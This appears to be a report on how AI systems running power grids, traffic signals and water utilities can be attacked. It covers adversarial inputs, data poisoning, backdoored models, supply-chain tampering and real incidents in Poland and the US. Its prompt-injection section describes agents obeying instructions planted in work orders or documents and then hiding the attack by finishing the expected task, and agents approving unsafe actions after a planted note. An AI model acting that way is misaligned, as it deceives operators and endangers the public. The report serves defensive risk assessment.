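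The software had filled the gaps with zeros, so the model could not distinguish a missing reading from a real zero. This turned a loss of availability into a loss of integrity inside the model. A version that also received a list of the missing readings scored above 81%, so much of the damage came from this crude way of filling gaps. Blocking is at least obvious, because the reports stop arriving.

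### Small changes aimed at the model

False data injection exploits the check on the readings. An adversarial example exploits the trained model that uses them. Such a model can react sharply to slight changes in particular inputs, and an attacker who finds those inputs can cause a large error with a change that nobody notices:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

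Here *x* is the true input, *δ* is the attacker's change, *f* is the model and *y* is the right answer. *L* measures how wrong the output is. The attacker looks for the *δ* that makes *L* as large as possible while keeping the size of *δ* below a limit, *ε*.

An attacker with a copy of the model (white-box access) can calculate which way to move each input and then take several small steps in that direction. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and has to learn from its responses. Kortmann and Cramer (2026) point out in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* that energy researchers often use "adversarial attack" and "false data injection" interchangeably. Both terms can apply to the same set of false readings.

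Kortmann and Cramer's own experiment, from July 2026, concerns the electricity costs of a factory that takes part in demand response. The factory forecasts the next day's electricity prices and runs hardest in the cheap hours. Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network on German market data to forecast prices from the previous day's prices and the expected demand, wind and solar output. A white-box attacker then altered those inputs. The experiment was run entirely in simulation, and the baseline was a factory running at a constant rate through November 2024.

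Four simulated electrolysis plants kept more than 90% of their savings when the attacker's changes were small enough to escape a person's notice. The aluminium plant, for instance, saved €305,000 over the month without an attack and €16,800 less under the more damaging attack. With changes five times as large, the plant would have done better to ignore prices altogether, but Kortmann and Cramer consider changes of that size easy to spot. They set the limit for what a person would miss by inspecting the altered curves themselves.

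An attack that swapped the cheap and expensive hours in the forecast cost the plants more than one that pushed the forecast as far off as possible, even though the second attack caused two to three times the forecasting error. The second attack did less damage because when every hour looks more expensive, the cheapest hours still look cheapest. An assessor who measured only forecast accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second attack was worse.

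The reassuring result also applies to only one plant at a time. Kortmann and Cramer did not simulate the risk at the charger company, where one false price could lead hundreds of thousands of customers to charge in the same hour.

### Learned controllers for grids and traffic lights

A controller acts on its inputs without a person or scheduling program in between. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) attacked one that relieves overloaded power lines by rerouting current through a small simulated grid. The controller had learned its job through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher score. The attackers had black-box access to the controller and could alter only its input readings.

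The controller mostly kept more than 90% of its usual score when its readings had random faults or when every reading was changed by a calculated amount of up to 10%. The grid also kept running nearly as long as before. Tjhay and colleagues then trained an attacker to choose its moments and targets, and both the score and the running time fell below 30% of their usual levels. The experiment does not show whether the difference came from good timing or from the trained attacker's ability to replace readings with zero or a very large number, which an ordinary range check might reject.

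In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested a learned controller against a white-box attacker. The controller was meant to keep voltages on a simulated local network within 5% of nominal, but it allowed 650 violations over 50 simulated days even without an attack. Falsified voltage readings raised the count to 5,437. A cruder attack pushed far more of the readings to the maximum allowed change but caused only 3,000 violations, so how the changes were targeted mattered more than how large they were.

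Those changes could shift each reading by 10% of nominal voltage, the full width of the permitted band, which is not a small change by an engineer's standards. The result shows what an attacker could do with a copy of the controller and unrestricted control of its sensor readings, but it is weak evidence about attacks that have to stay hidden.

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, gave their attacker much less access. They simulated a real junction in Cologne, where every ten seconds a learned controller uses radio reports about the queues to choose which directions get a green light. The attacker has no access to the model but can send false reports of waiting vehicles on one approach road.

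Ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.3 seconds to 15.4, and twenty raised it to 27.2. With ten false vehicles, drivers on the attacker's own road waited 1.7 seconds, while drivers on the other three roads waited 14.8.

The simple attack of always reporting the longest queue allowed was at least as effective as a calculated one, so keeping the model secret would have provided very little protection. A method that struck only at supposedly critical moments had no effect.

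A fixed-time signal at the same junction produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds. Even under attack, the AI kept waits shorter than that, although a better-tuned timer would narrow the gap. The AI did worse than the timer, at about 56 seconds, only against an unrealistic attacker who had the model and could alter every input at will. For a city choosing between the two, the comparison with the timer matters more than the fivefold increase in waiting.

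The experiment could not have produced the crash in Teichmann's example. The controller had eight settings, and none gave conflicting directions a green light at the same time. False queue reports could make it choose badly among these safe settings, but an attacker who wanted a collision would have to bypass that restriction by attacking a part of the system closer to the lamps.

### Training data, the model and its updates

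These researchers all falsified the inputs to finished models. Tjhay and colleagues justify the choice by assuming that grid companies keep their models on secure systems and can quickly restore or retrain them. That may be true of a national grid operator, but an assessor should check whether it is true of a small water company whose supplier trains the model on rented servers.

An attacker with write access to the stored training data can poison it. If the system keeps learning from its own recent operation, an attacker may also be able to corrupt the model by feeding it false readings for long enough. The resulting errors persist after the attacker has left and the sensors read correctly again. Investigators can detect the tampering by comparing the stored data with a clean copy, if someone kept one. By the time anyone suspects the model, the access logs from the original intrusion may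 be gone.

An attacker who can write to the model file or the update system can alter the model directly, without touching the training data. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes altered language models that work normally until a particular input triggers the hidden behaviour. Acceptance tests are unlikely to contain that input, so the model would pass them.

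A digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents) normally reveals tampering, because an altered file's fingerprint no longer matches the original's. This check fails if the attacker got into the provider's own systems, because the provider then publishes the altered file as the official version, along with its matching fingerprint. Every customer who installs the update also receives the change. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists firmware and supply-chain attacks as a separate class.

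Settings and equipment records belong on the same list, though they seem unlikely targets. Local electricity networks carry power on three conductors, called phases. When Xia recorded a single solar installation on the wrong phase, the safety check approved 42% of unsafe requests with no attacker involved. Xia observes that a malicious edit and a clerical error look the same in the data. Only a log of who changed the record, and when, would help tell them apart.

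### Text that a language model reads

A language model receives its instructions and the content it processes as one stream of text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, describes how attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which turns web pages, emails or the output of other software into instructions for the agent. The attacker doesn't need a login to the plant's systems if they can put text where the agent will read it.

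*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists equipment descriptions, supplier documents, tickets and alarm notes as possible carriers of an attacker's instructions in a grid control centre. In the paper's example, a tampered work order tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is correctly written, so it passes a format check, but carrying it out could overload other lines or cut off part of the network.

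The planted text normally stays in the document, and the action log should show what the agent did, but the agent's final answer may show no sign of the attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that an attack could go unnoticed if the agent returned to its original task after following the hidden instruction. An operator who reads only the answer would see the expected summary of the work order.

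Success rates vary too much for any one figure to be useful:

- In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), hidden instructions in industrial product documents worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. On predictive maintenance, instructions to falsify the output worked 97% of the time, while instructions to suppress information worked 27% of the time.
- In *NetInjectBench* (2026), undefended agents that manage computer networks chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. With a second language-model pass as a check, the figure was 10%.
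- In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, an average of 19.6% of attempts compromised the agent.
- In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), 5.6% of 14,560 runs fully succeeded, and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%.

The differences come partly from the models and partly from how each team chose its attacks and defined success. Rafy's simulated agent proposed unsafe actions in 84% of attacked trials, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because Rafy set the agent to do so in order to test a safeguard.

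*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured physical consequences in simulation. Five language-model agents ran a simplified, text-only nuclear control room. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session, posing as someone such as a regulator, a manager or a supplier with a safety advisory, and could adapt each message to the agents' responses. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions. Unsafe actions that the attacker had not provoked did not count.

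Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against teams built on four models. The teams lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. A third of the sessions defeated at least one team, but none defeated all four. In a larger set of trials, with new attacks generated against each model, teams built on Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 37.5% of sessions and teams built on GPT-5.4 mini in 23.7%. The simulator has no realistic reactor physics, and all four models were smaller or older than the best available by late 2026. The rates therefore measure how well these agents resisted persuasion, not the chance of an accident at a plant.

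Xia tested newer models in November 2026 and found them hard to mislead with false readings. Three Claude models decided on requests to export solar power, using the same falsified readings that had defeated the safety check. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a voltage violation, whereas a simple program that relied on the network estimate carried out all 174 requests. The models usually checked customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control, and found higher voltages there than in the estimate.

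However, nothing forced the agents to read the meters. When Xia added a note saying that verification was not required, they approved three of 87 unsafe requests in full, two of them without reading a meter. Their caution also meant that they released only 68% to 76% of the power requested in safe cases. An agent at a site without independent meters would have had no independent readings to check against.

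### The host computer and the supplier's connection

An attacker who controls the computer that runs the AI doesn't need most of the subtler attacks. With administrator rights, the attacker can change the incoming readings, the model in memory, the outgoing commands and the figures on any screen the same machine feeds. Attackers usually get those rights through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw.

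An AI agent can give an attacker another route into the system. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes scenarios in which injected instructions lead an agent to install malicious software on the computer it runs on, while the user still receives the expected answer. The attacker can then get into that computer and everything it can reach. The usual evidence is log-ins, new files and unfamiliar network connections, but an intruder with full control can delete local records, so copies kept elsewhere are more reliable.

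A supplier's remote connection gives an attacker similar power with less effort at the site. The attacker needs the supplier's credentials or a foothold in its cloud service, and can then reach every customer that service manages. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in solar inverters and cloud platforms from three major vendors. Some of these vulnerabilities could have let an attacker take over whole fleets of inverters. To the operator, the intrusion looks like scheduled maintenance unless someone checks remote sessions and changes against work orders and finds a session at the wrong hour or a change without an order.

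### The command sent out

At the end of the path, an attacker can forge the command to the equipment. This requires either access to the network between the AI system and the equipment or valid credentials for the equipment's control interface. As Wyman notes, most control protocols do not check who sent a command, so network access alone may be enough.

A forged command sent directly to the equipment bypasses the model, so the model's quality doesn't matter. If the sensor readings are accurate, the AI will detect the unwanted change and try to correct it, which gives an attacker good reason to falsify the readings too. The clearest trace of the attack is a command that appears in the equipment's log but not in the AI system's log, and finding it requires keeping the two logs on different machines.

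### The charger service's paths, ranked by consequence

The fictional charger service can switch up to 2,400 MW, which is more than the grid's reserve of 1,800 MW. The table ranks attack paths on the service by the worst result each could produce, regardless of how likely that result is.

| | Path | Access needed | Worst result | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered charger software | The update system | All available chargers start together and go on obeying the attacker after the service shuts down | Changed software on hundreds of thousands of home devices |
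| 2 | The company's servers | An administrator's or supplier's remote log-in | Valid start orders reach all the chargers within seconds | Log-in and command records, if copies exist elsewhere |
| 3 | Blocked communication | Enough traffic to overwhelm the servers | Every waiting car starts charging, if that is what chargers do when they lose contact | An obvious outage |
| 4 | False electricity prices | The price feed | Charging piles up in a falsely cheap hour | A mismatch with published prices |
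| 5 | Poisoned data on drivers' habits | The stored training data | Charging drifts towards hours of high demand | A gradual change in the daily pattern |
| 6 | A single charger | One home's internet connection | 6 kW switches at the wrong time | A puzzled driver |

Altered software ranks above the servers because it lets chargers continue the attack without orders. The company can stop forged orders by disconnecting its servers, but that would not stop these chargers.

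The third path, which is easy to miss, is through the chargers' response to losing contact with the servers. A designer might sensibly make each charger start by itself when this happens, so that no driver wakes up to an empty battery. This fallback is harmless in one charger, but across 400,000 it lets an attacker with no log-in switch on the whole waiting load at nearly the same moment by knocking the servers offline. The authority record should include what the chargers do when they lose contact.

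Kortmann and Cramer's reassuring result does not apply to the price feed. They assumed an attacker who has to stay unnoticed for a month, but here a false, very low price for one hour on a winter evening could be enough to cause damage. The damage depends on whether the company caps how many cars may charge at once.

The table omits prompt injection because the service contains no language model. If the company gave a customer-support chatbot permission to alter charging times, prompt injection would belong in the table. Its rank would depend on whether the chatbot could change one customer's settings or everyone's.

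## Judge how likely an attack is

Engineers estimate how often equipment fails by counting past failures. If 1,000 pumps run for ten years and 50 of them seize up, a pump fails about once in 200 years of running, and the rate will probably be about the same next year. Cyberattacks are much harder to predict this way, because attackers choose their targets and timing, and change methods when a defence works. Assessors still need some idea of how likely an attack is, because few operators can afford to defend every attack path equally well.

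### Why failure counts mislead

Suppose a grid is badly short of spare capacity for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours. A random fault has about a 1 in 440 chance of falling in one of those hours, which can make the risk look negligible. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who already has access, because the attacker can wait for one of those hours.

An intruder may already be inside a system that has gone a year without an incident, because attackers can wait before they act. In Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape*, a security vendor's analysis of past incidents, the average gap between an intruder's first activity and the effect on OT was 185 days. US officials have also warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the group hides inside American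 infrastructure and keeps its access in case of a conflict.

Failure statistics also tend to treat sites as independent. If 30 sites each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that all 30 are breached that year is 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> when the breaches are unrelated, but close to 1% when all the sites use the same password.

The rate of attacks can change for reasons unrelated to the equipment. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) attributes a recent escalation to hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers began with controllers made by Rockwell Automation and later targeted those made by Schneider Electric and Siemens, so a utility that felt safe because it owned a different brand could have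 become a target within months.

Counts of past attacks are also too low. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* summarises findings by Dragos that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring. About 30% of Dragos's incident response cases in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most of these nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in reporting this gap, but a case in Poland also shows how easily an attack can be mistaken for an accident.

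### Poland, 29 December 2025

Attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat-and-power plant in Poland on one day, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident response team, likens the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The attackers got into the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They disabled the controllers that let the grid company monitor and operate the sites remotely. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. The farms kept generating power, but the grid company lost contact with them. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, though losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

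The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there dated back to March 2025, but investigators could not confirm that the same intruders were behind all of it. When the attackers tried to wipe the plant's computers, security software stopped the process on more than 100 machines. The attacks did not stop electricity generation or heat supply, according to Paganini (2026) in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*.

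A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to a loss of supply. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped the controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and its water treatment system. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

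Maintenance was under way at the plant that day, so staff first blamed a contractor's error and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and the analysis took more than three months. If the smaller plant had been the only target, the shutdown might have been counted as human error in the statistics.

The route into the smaller plant was also new. The attackers broke into a wind farm and crossed from there to the plant over a private mobile network that the grid company managed. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used this route. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (July 2026) recommends private mobile networks as one way to isolate equipment. That advice can still be sound, because the Polish network had a setting that let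 any connected device contact any other. But a utility that followed the advice without checking that setting could open the same route.

The attackers in Poland reached more than 30 energy sites in one day but caused no loss of supply to customers. If an assessor counts only blackouts, the estimate of frequency will omit this attack. But counting every breach as a potential blackout would ignore the reserves and operators that prevented one.

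### American water systems in 2026

In late July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at water utilities across the United States. More than 30 community systems in Minnesota were among the first to report attacks. In the small town of Braham, a pump at the treatment plant stopped, and the town used water from a storage tank until workers restarted the pump by hand a couple of hours later.

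The attackers typically changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out. The FBI and EPA recorded cases of lost water pressure and flooding, and noted that the severity depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. An alert from CISA (2026) also mentions boil-water notices and prolonged manual operation. Authorities suspect that groups linked to Iran carried out the attacks.

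SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* gives the first official count, which was more than 100 internet-exposed systems in at least 12 states, with no significant disruption. In December, McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* that the hackers behind the summer's attacks had compromised hundreds of US treatment facilities and hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

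The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. One hundred targets in July would mean attackers went after roughly one system in 1,500 that month. If "hundreds" means 300, the figure for the summer is about one in 500. Both figures are rough because one utility may own several exposed systems.

Neither average tells a particular utility much about its own risk. The attackers looked for controllers connected directly to the open internet, often with the manufacturer's default password. The risk was much higher than one in 500 for utilities with such a controller and much lower for the rest. Calculating the risk for utilities with exposed controllers would require the number of those controllers, which the official alerts do not give. The evidence is therefore much better suited to ranking utilities by exposure than to estimating a rate of attack.

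An earlier part of the campaign was more dangerous than the lock-outs. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury found that attackers had altered controllers' programs to disable critical shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. At one victim, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. An estimate that treats the failures of a pump and its alarm as unrelated would be far too low for this kind of attack.

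Britain may have had a longer outage. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers caused a power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. The type of plant and the equipment involved are unknown, so this case is of little help in estimating how likely an attack is.

### Attackers who use AI

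On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which run equipment in factories, water plants and the energy sector (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, AA26-231A, 2026). The scripts pass for legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's data and program. The targeted models include safety controllers.

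NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA think the attackers are exploring targets and testing methods to prepare for later disruption. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack tools. Their advisory gives no number of victims, reports no physical damage and does not identify the attackers. It is good evidence that attackers use AI this way, but it does little to show how much more often attacks will succeed.

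Whether AI makes physical damage more likely depends partly on what has been holding attackers back. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers the security company Kaspersky's round-up of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary intrusions into office systems. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended mainly on whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced open valves in the refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them.

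A model that can plan the whole attack might supply that understanding, whereas a script that logs in to a controller does not. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a test of this by Frenos, which sells security testing for industrial systems. Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to assemble the steps to a specific objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

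| Models tested by Frenos | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best performers | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Each model made 252 attempts on average, so chance cannot explain the gap between 90% and 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, check whether some models refused to help, or find out why three models classed as frontier did so much worse than the best three.

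The test also measured plans, which may look complete but fail at a real plant. Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results. But it guided the models with fairly simple software, and its co-founder expects that better software would have raised their scores. Results from a public evaluator that names its models, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, should carry more weight in an estimate.

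Even at the lowest success rate, 5.2%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 93% chance of getting at least one workable plan, if the attempts are independent. But the attacker still has to recognise the workable plan among the 50, which takes either knowledge of the process or a copy of the equipment to practise on. AI has probably helped attackers more with producing plans than with recognising which ones will work.

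*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Frenos chief executive Brian Proctor, who says that attackers are now limited by time rather than expertise, and that "time is getting shorter". If he is right, an estimate of attack likelihood based on attacks before 2026 is too low, particularly for small utilities that skilled attackers used to ignore.

### No public case of a compromised infrastructure AI

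As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have caused physical harm by compromising an AI system that runs or advises infrastructure. In Poland and at the American water utilities, the attackers targeted conventional controllers, network equipment and office computers. AI appears in these cases only as a tool of the attackers. For example, CERT Polska suspects that a language model wrote part of the file-wiping program used against the manufacturer.

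If failures were random, an assessor could learn a lot from an empty record. If 1,000 AI systems had each run for three years without a failure, the assessor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one failure per 1,000 years of operation. That calculation assumes that the rate is constant and that someone would have noticed any failure. Neither assumption is safe here, because the number and authority of AI systems are growing quickly and few OT networks are monitored.

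The lack of recorded attacks on these AI systems may also mean that attackers had easier options. An intruder who can log in to a pump's controller with a default password has no reason to manipulate the model that advises on pumping. As utilities take their controllers off the internet, the AI system and its supplier's connection may become the easiest way in.

An assessor can still set an upper limit on the likelihood of attacks that work through the model. An attacker needs access to a price feed to falsify it, so this attack cannot be more frequent than breaches of the feed. The laboratory studies of manipulated models indicate what might happen after such a breach, but they do not measure how often breaches occur. The best available evidence on how often attackers gain access comes from conventional systems, because AI runs on the same kinds of servers and networks and people reach it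 through the same kinds of log-in.

A conventional timer on the same servers would be about as easy to take over as the AI system. The AI system can also be attacked through its training data and inputs, but its likelihood estimate should be higher only to the extent that those paths are easier than the ones both systems share.

### Frequency bands or an assumed breach

An assessor can place each attack scenario in one of the frequency bands below. Each band covers a tenfold range, which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

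| Band | Expected frequency | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | More than once in 10 years | Over 10% |
| Occasional | Once in 10 to 100 years | 1% to 10% |
| Rare | Once in 100 to 1,000 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| Very rare | Less than once in 1,000 years | Under 0.1% |

Likelihood bands let an operator compare a cyberattack with a flood or a burst main and divide a budget between them. The assessor also has to write down reasons, which a colleague or regulator can challenge. The attacks on water utilities support the method to some extent, because internet exposure would have been a good guide to which utilities were in danger.

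But the figures can look far more reliable than they are. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by a whole band, and a war or a new tool can change the estimate within weeks. A low band can also become an excuse to ignore the risk. Before December 2025, an assessor who relied on past incidents would have called an attack through a private mobile network very rare, or left it out.

Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering method avoids this difficulty by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. Staff list the events the organisation could not tolerate and score them by severity. They then map the equipment, suppliers and information that each event depends on, and work out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, they change the design so that the event becomes impossible or does less damage.

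Nobody using this method has to guess what a foreign government will do next year. A surge tank works against accidents as well as attacks, whichever route the attacker takes. At the smaller Polish plant, for example, an engineer did not have to foresee the route through the wind farm to ask what would happen if someone stopped the turbine's controller.

Assuming a breach sets no limit on spending, because every severe event then deserves attention, however hard it would be to cause. A water company with three employees cannot redesign its whole plant. Ranking events by severity would also have put the July lock-outs near the bottom because each did little harm, although hundreds of small disruptions in one summer are a serious problem for the country. Staff also still have to judge likelihood to some extent when they decide which events an attacker could plausibly cause.

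For AI in infrastructure, it makes sense to rank scenarios by consequence first and to keep every one that could endanger many people, whatever its likelihood band. Bands are more useful for the remaining choices, such as which moderate problem to fix first or whether AI is worth installing at all. For these, the assessor can check whether moving each scenario up or down one band changes the decision. If it doesn't, there is no need to argue about which band is right.

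### A band for the charger service

In the worst scenarios for the fictional charger company, an intruder gains control of the chargers and starts enough of them at once to exhaust the grid's reserve. The yearly likelihood is the chance of such a breach in a given year multiplied by the chance that the intruder uses it this way. The calculation doesn't include a separate probability that the attack comes at a bad hour for the grid, because the intruder can choose the hour.

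No public record gives a breach rate for companies like this one, so the inputs are judgements. The company has internet-facing servers, an update system and suppliers with remote log-ins, but it also has a competent security team. A 5% chance per year of a breach that gives command of the chargers seems reasonable. In a quiet year, most intruders want money, and perhaps one in ten would try to disturb the grid. In a year when a hostile state is attacking the country's infrastructure, the figure might be one in two. If one year in four is hostile, the sum is:

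$$0.05 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.5\right) = 0.01$$

The result is 1% per year, or once in 100 years, which is on the line between rare and occasional. If the chance of a breach were 1% instead of 5%, the result would be once in 500 years, which is clearly rare.

The occasional band is the better choice. The calculation uses the same chance of a breach in hostile years, when it would probably be higher. This attack also needs little of the knowledge whose absence has limited damage elsewhere, because the service sends a "start charging" order every night and a cold winter evening is an obvious time to misuse it. There are good reasons not to go a band higher, since nobody has publicly carried out such an attack and it works only if at least 300,000 cars are plugged in and ready to charge.

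Blocked communication, which makes chargers start by themselves when they lose contact with the servers, needs a separate estimate. Ordinary faults can also take the servers offline, so the company's own failure records are useful here. An online service is likely to have an outage more than once in ten years, which puts a mass start in the frequent band. Most accidental outages would happen at a harmless hour, but anyone who noticed the jump in demand after one could cause another on a winter evening.

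## Calculate how much worse a compromise makes the harm

An assessor can calculate a risk multiplier from two estimates for the same system: the harm to expect in a year with attacks included, and the harm to expect from accidental failures alone. Teichmann describes the idea only in words, but the formula is short:

$$M=\frac{H_{\text{faults}}+H_{\text{attacks}}}{H_{\text{faults}}}$$

*H* is the expected yearly harm. For each type of event, it equals the number of events per year, times the chance that the safeguards fail to stop one, times the harm it then causes. An accident that happens once in 100 years and injures 50 people counts as half an injury per year. Attacks add no harm if *M* is 1, and ten times as much harm as accidents cause if *M* is 11.

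Attacks can raise the multiplier in four ways:

- Many devices fail together, so each event does more harm.
- The attacker picks a moment when the system has little to spare.
- The intrusion that causes the fault also defeats the safeguards against it.
- The attacker hides the effects, so the event lasts longer.

These factors interact, so estimating them separately and multiplying the results isn't safe. Switching on more chargers does little harm until the total approaches what the grid can absorb, after which each extra one does a great deal. Zografopoulos and colleagues similarly warn that physical, operational and digital weaknesses combine nonlinearly, so assessing only one misses the damage from simultaneous failures.

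The estimates also have to separate the attack's effect from that of normal operation. *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* (2026) includes a case study of attacks on the charging of 142 electric cars. The case study uses a day on which normal coordinated charging creates no new peak in demand, so any new peak must come from the attack.

### Chargers that fail separately or together

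Suppose that 1% of the fictional company's 400,000 chargers are on at the wrong time because of unrelated faults. That is 4,000 chargers drawing 6 kW each, or 24 MW. The number varies from moment to moment, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of:

$$6\ \text{kW}\times\sqrt{400{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 378\ \text{kW}\approx 0.4\ \text{MW}$$

The error therefore stays between 23 and 25 MW about 99% of the time. The grid's 1,800 MW reserve is about 4,700 standard deviations above the mean error, so unrelated faults will never use it up.

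If one cause switches on every charger, the extra demand is 2,400 MW, a hundred times the usual error and more than the reserve can cover. The separate faults were harmless because most chargers were working correctly at any given moment, but a common-cause failure affects all of them at once.

How quickly the grid's frequency falls depends on the energy stored in its spinning turbines and generators. When demand exceeds supply, the difference comes out of this energy and the machines slow down. The initial rate of change is:

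$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the shortfall in megawatts and *E* is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. The factor of 2 arises because rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed loses about 2% of its energy.

On a 50 Hz grid with 150,000 MW-seconds of stored energy, a 2,400 MW shortfall makes the frequency fall at 0.4 Hz per second. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would take three seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, the level at which Britain's grid starts disconnecting customers automatically. Reserve power would start to act within that time, but a person in a control room could not. The 24 MW error from unrelated faults would make the frequency fall at only 0.004 Hz per second.

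The risk multiplier compares yearly harm, so dividing 2,400 MW by 24 MW does not give it. The estimate for accidents has to include bad updates and server outages, because either could also start all the chargers at once. Unrelated faults alone never exhaust the reserve, so if the assessor counted only those, the formula would divide by zero.

Suppose an ordinary fault causes a mass start once in ten years, and at least 300,000 cars are ready to charge for 200 of the year's 8,760 hours. A fault will then exhaust the reserve about 0.0023 times a year, or once in 440 years. The estimate for attacks, from the previous section, was 0.01 a year. The multiplier is:

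$$\frac{0.0023+0.01}{0.0023}\approx 5.4$$

The entire increase comes from the attacker choosing when to act. A mass start caused by an attacker is 44 times as likely as an accidental one to come at a dangerous hour, but it happens only a tenth as often.

The multiplier can rise even when the harm becomes less frequent. If the company improved its software so that accidental mass starts happened once a century, the multiplier would rise to about 45, although the reserve would run out less often overall (0.0102 times a year instead of 0.0123). An assessor should therefore always report the multiplier together with the total frequency.

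### Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019

The charger calculation assumes that added demand does harm only when it exceeds the 1,800 MW reserve. Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019 is a good test of that assumption. In that accident the grid lost generation, which lowers the frequency in the same way as adding demand.

The Electricity System Operator (ESO), which ran the British grid, was holding 1,022 MW of fast-acting reserve to cover the loss of its largest single source, which supplied 1,000 MW. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The table gives the sequence of events from the ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

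| What failed | Total lost | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsea wind farm, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station and about 150 MW of small generators | 1,131 MW | Falling quickly | About 350 MW of other small generators disconnected |
| Those other small generators | 1,481 MW | Down to 49.1 Hz | The fall stopped and a recovery began |
| A gas turbine at Little Barford, a minute later | 1,691 MW | Down to 48.8 Hz | About 1.15 million customers lost power |

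The formula explains the second row well. The grid had about 210,000 MW-seconds of stored energy, so a loss of 1,131 MW should have made the frequency fall at 0.135 Hz per second. Many small generators with different owners shared an old protective setting that disconnected them at 0.125 Hz per second, so they failed together.

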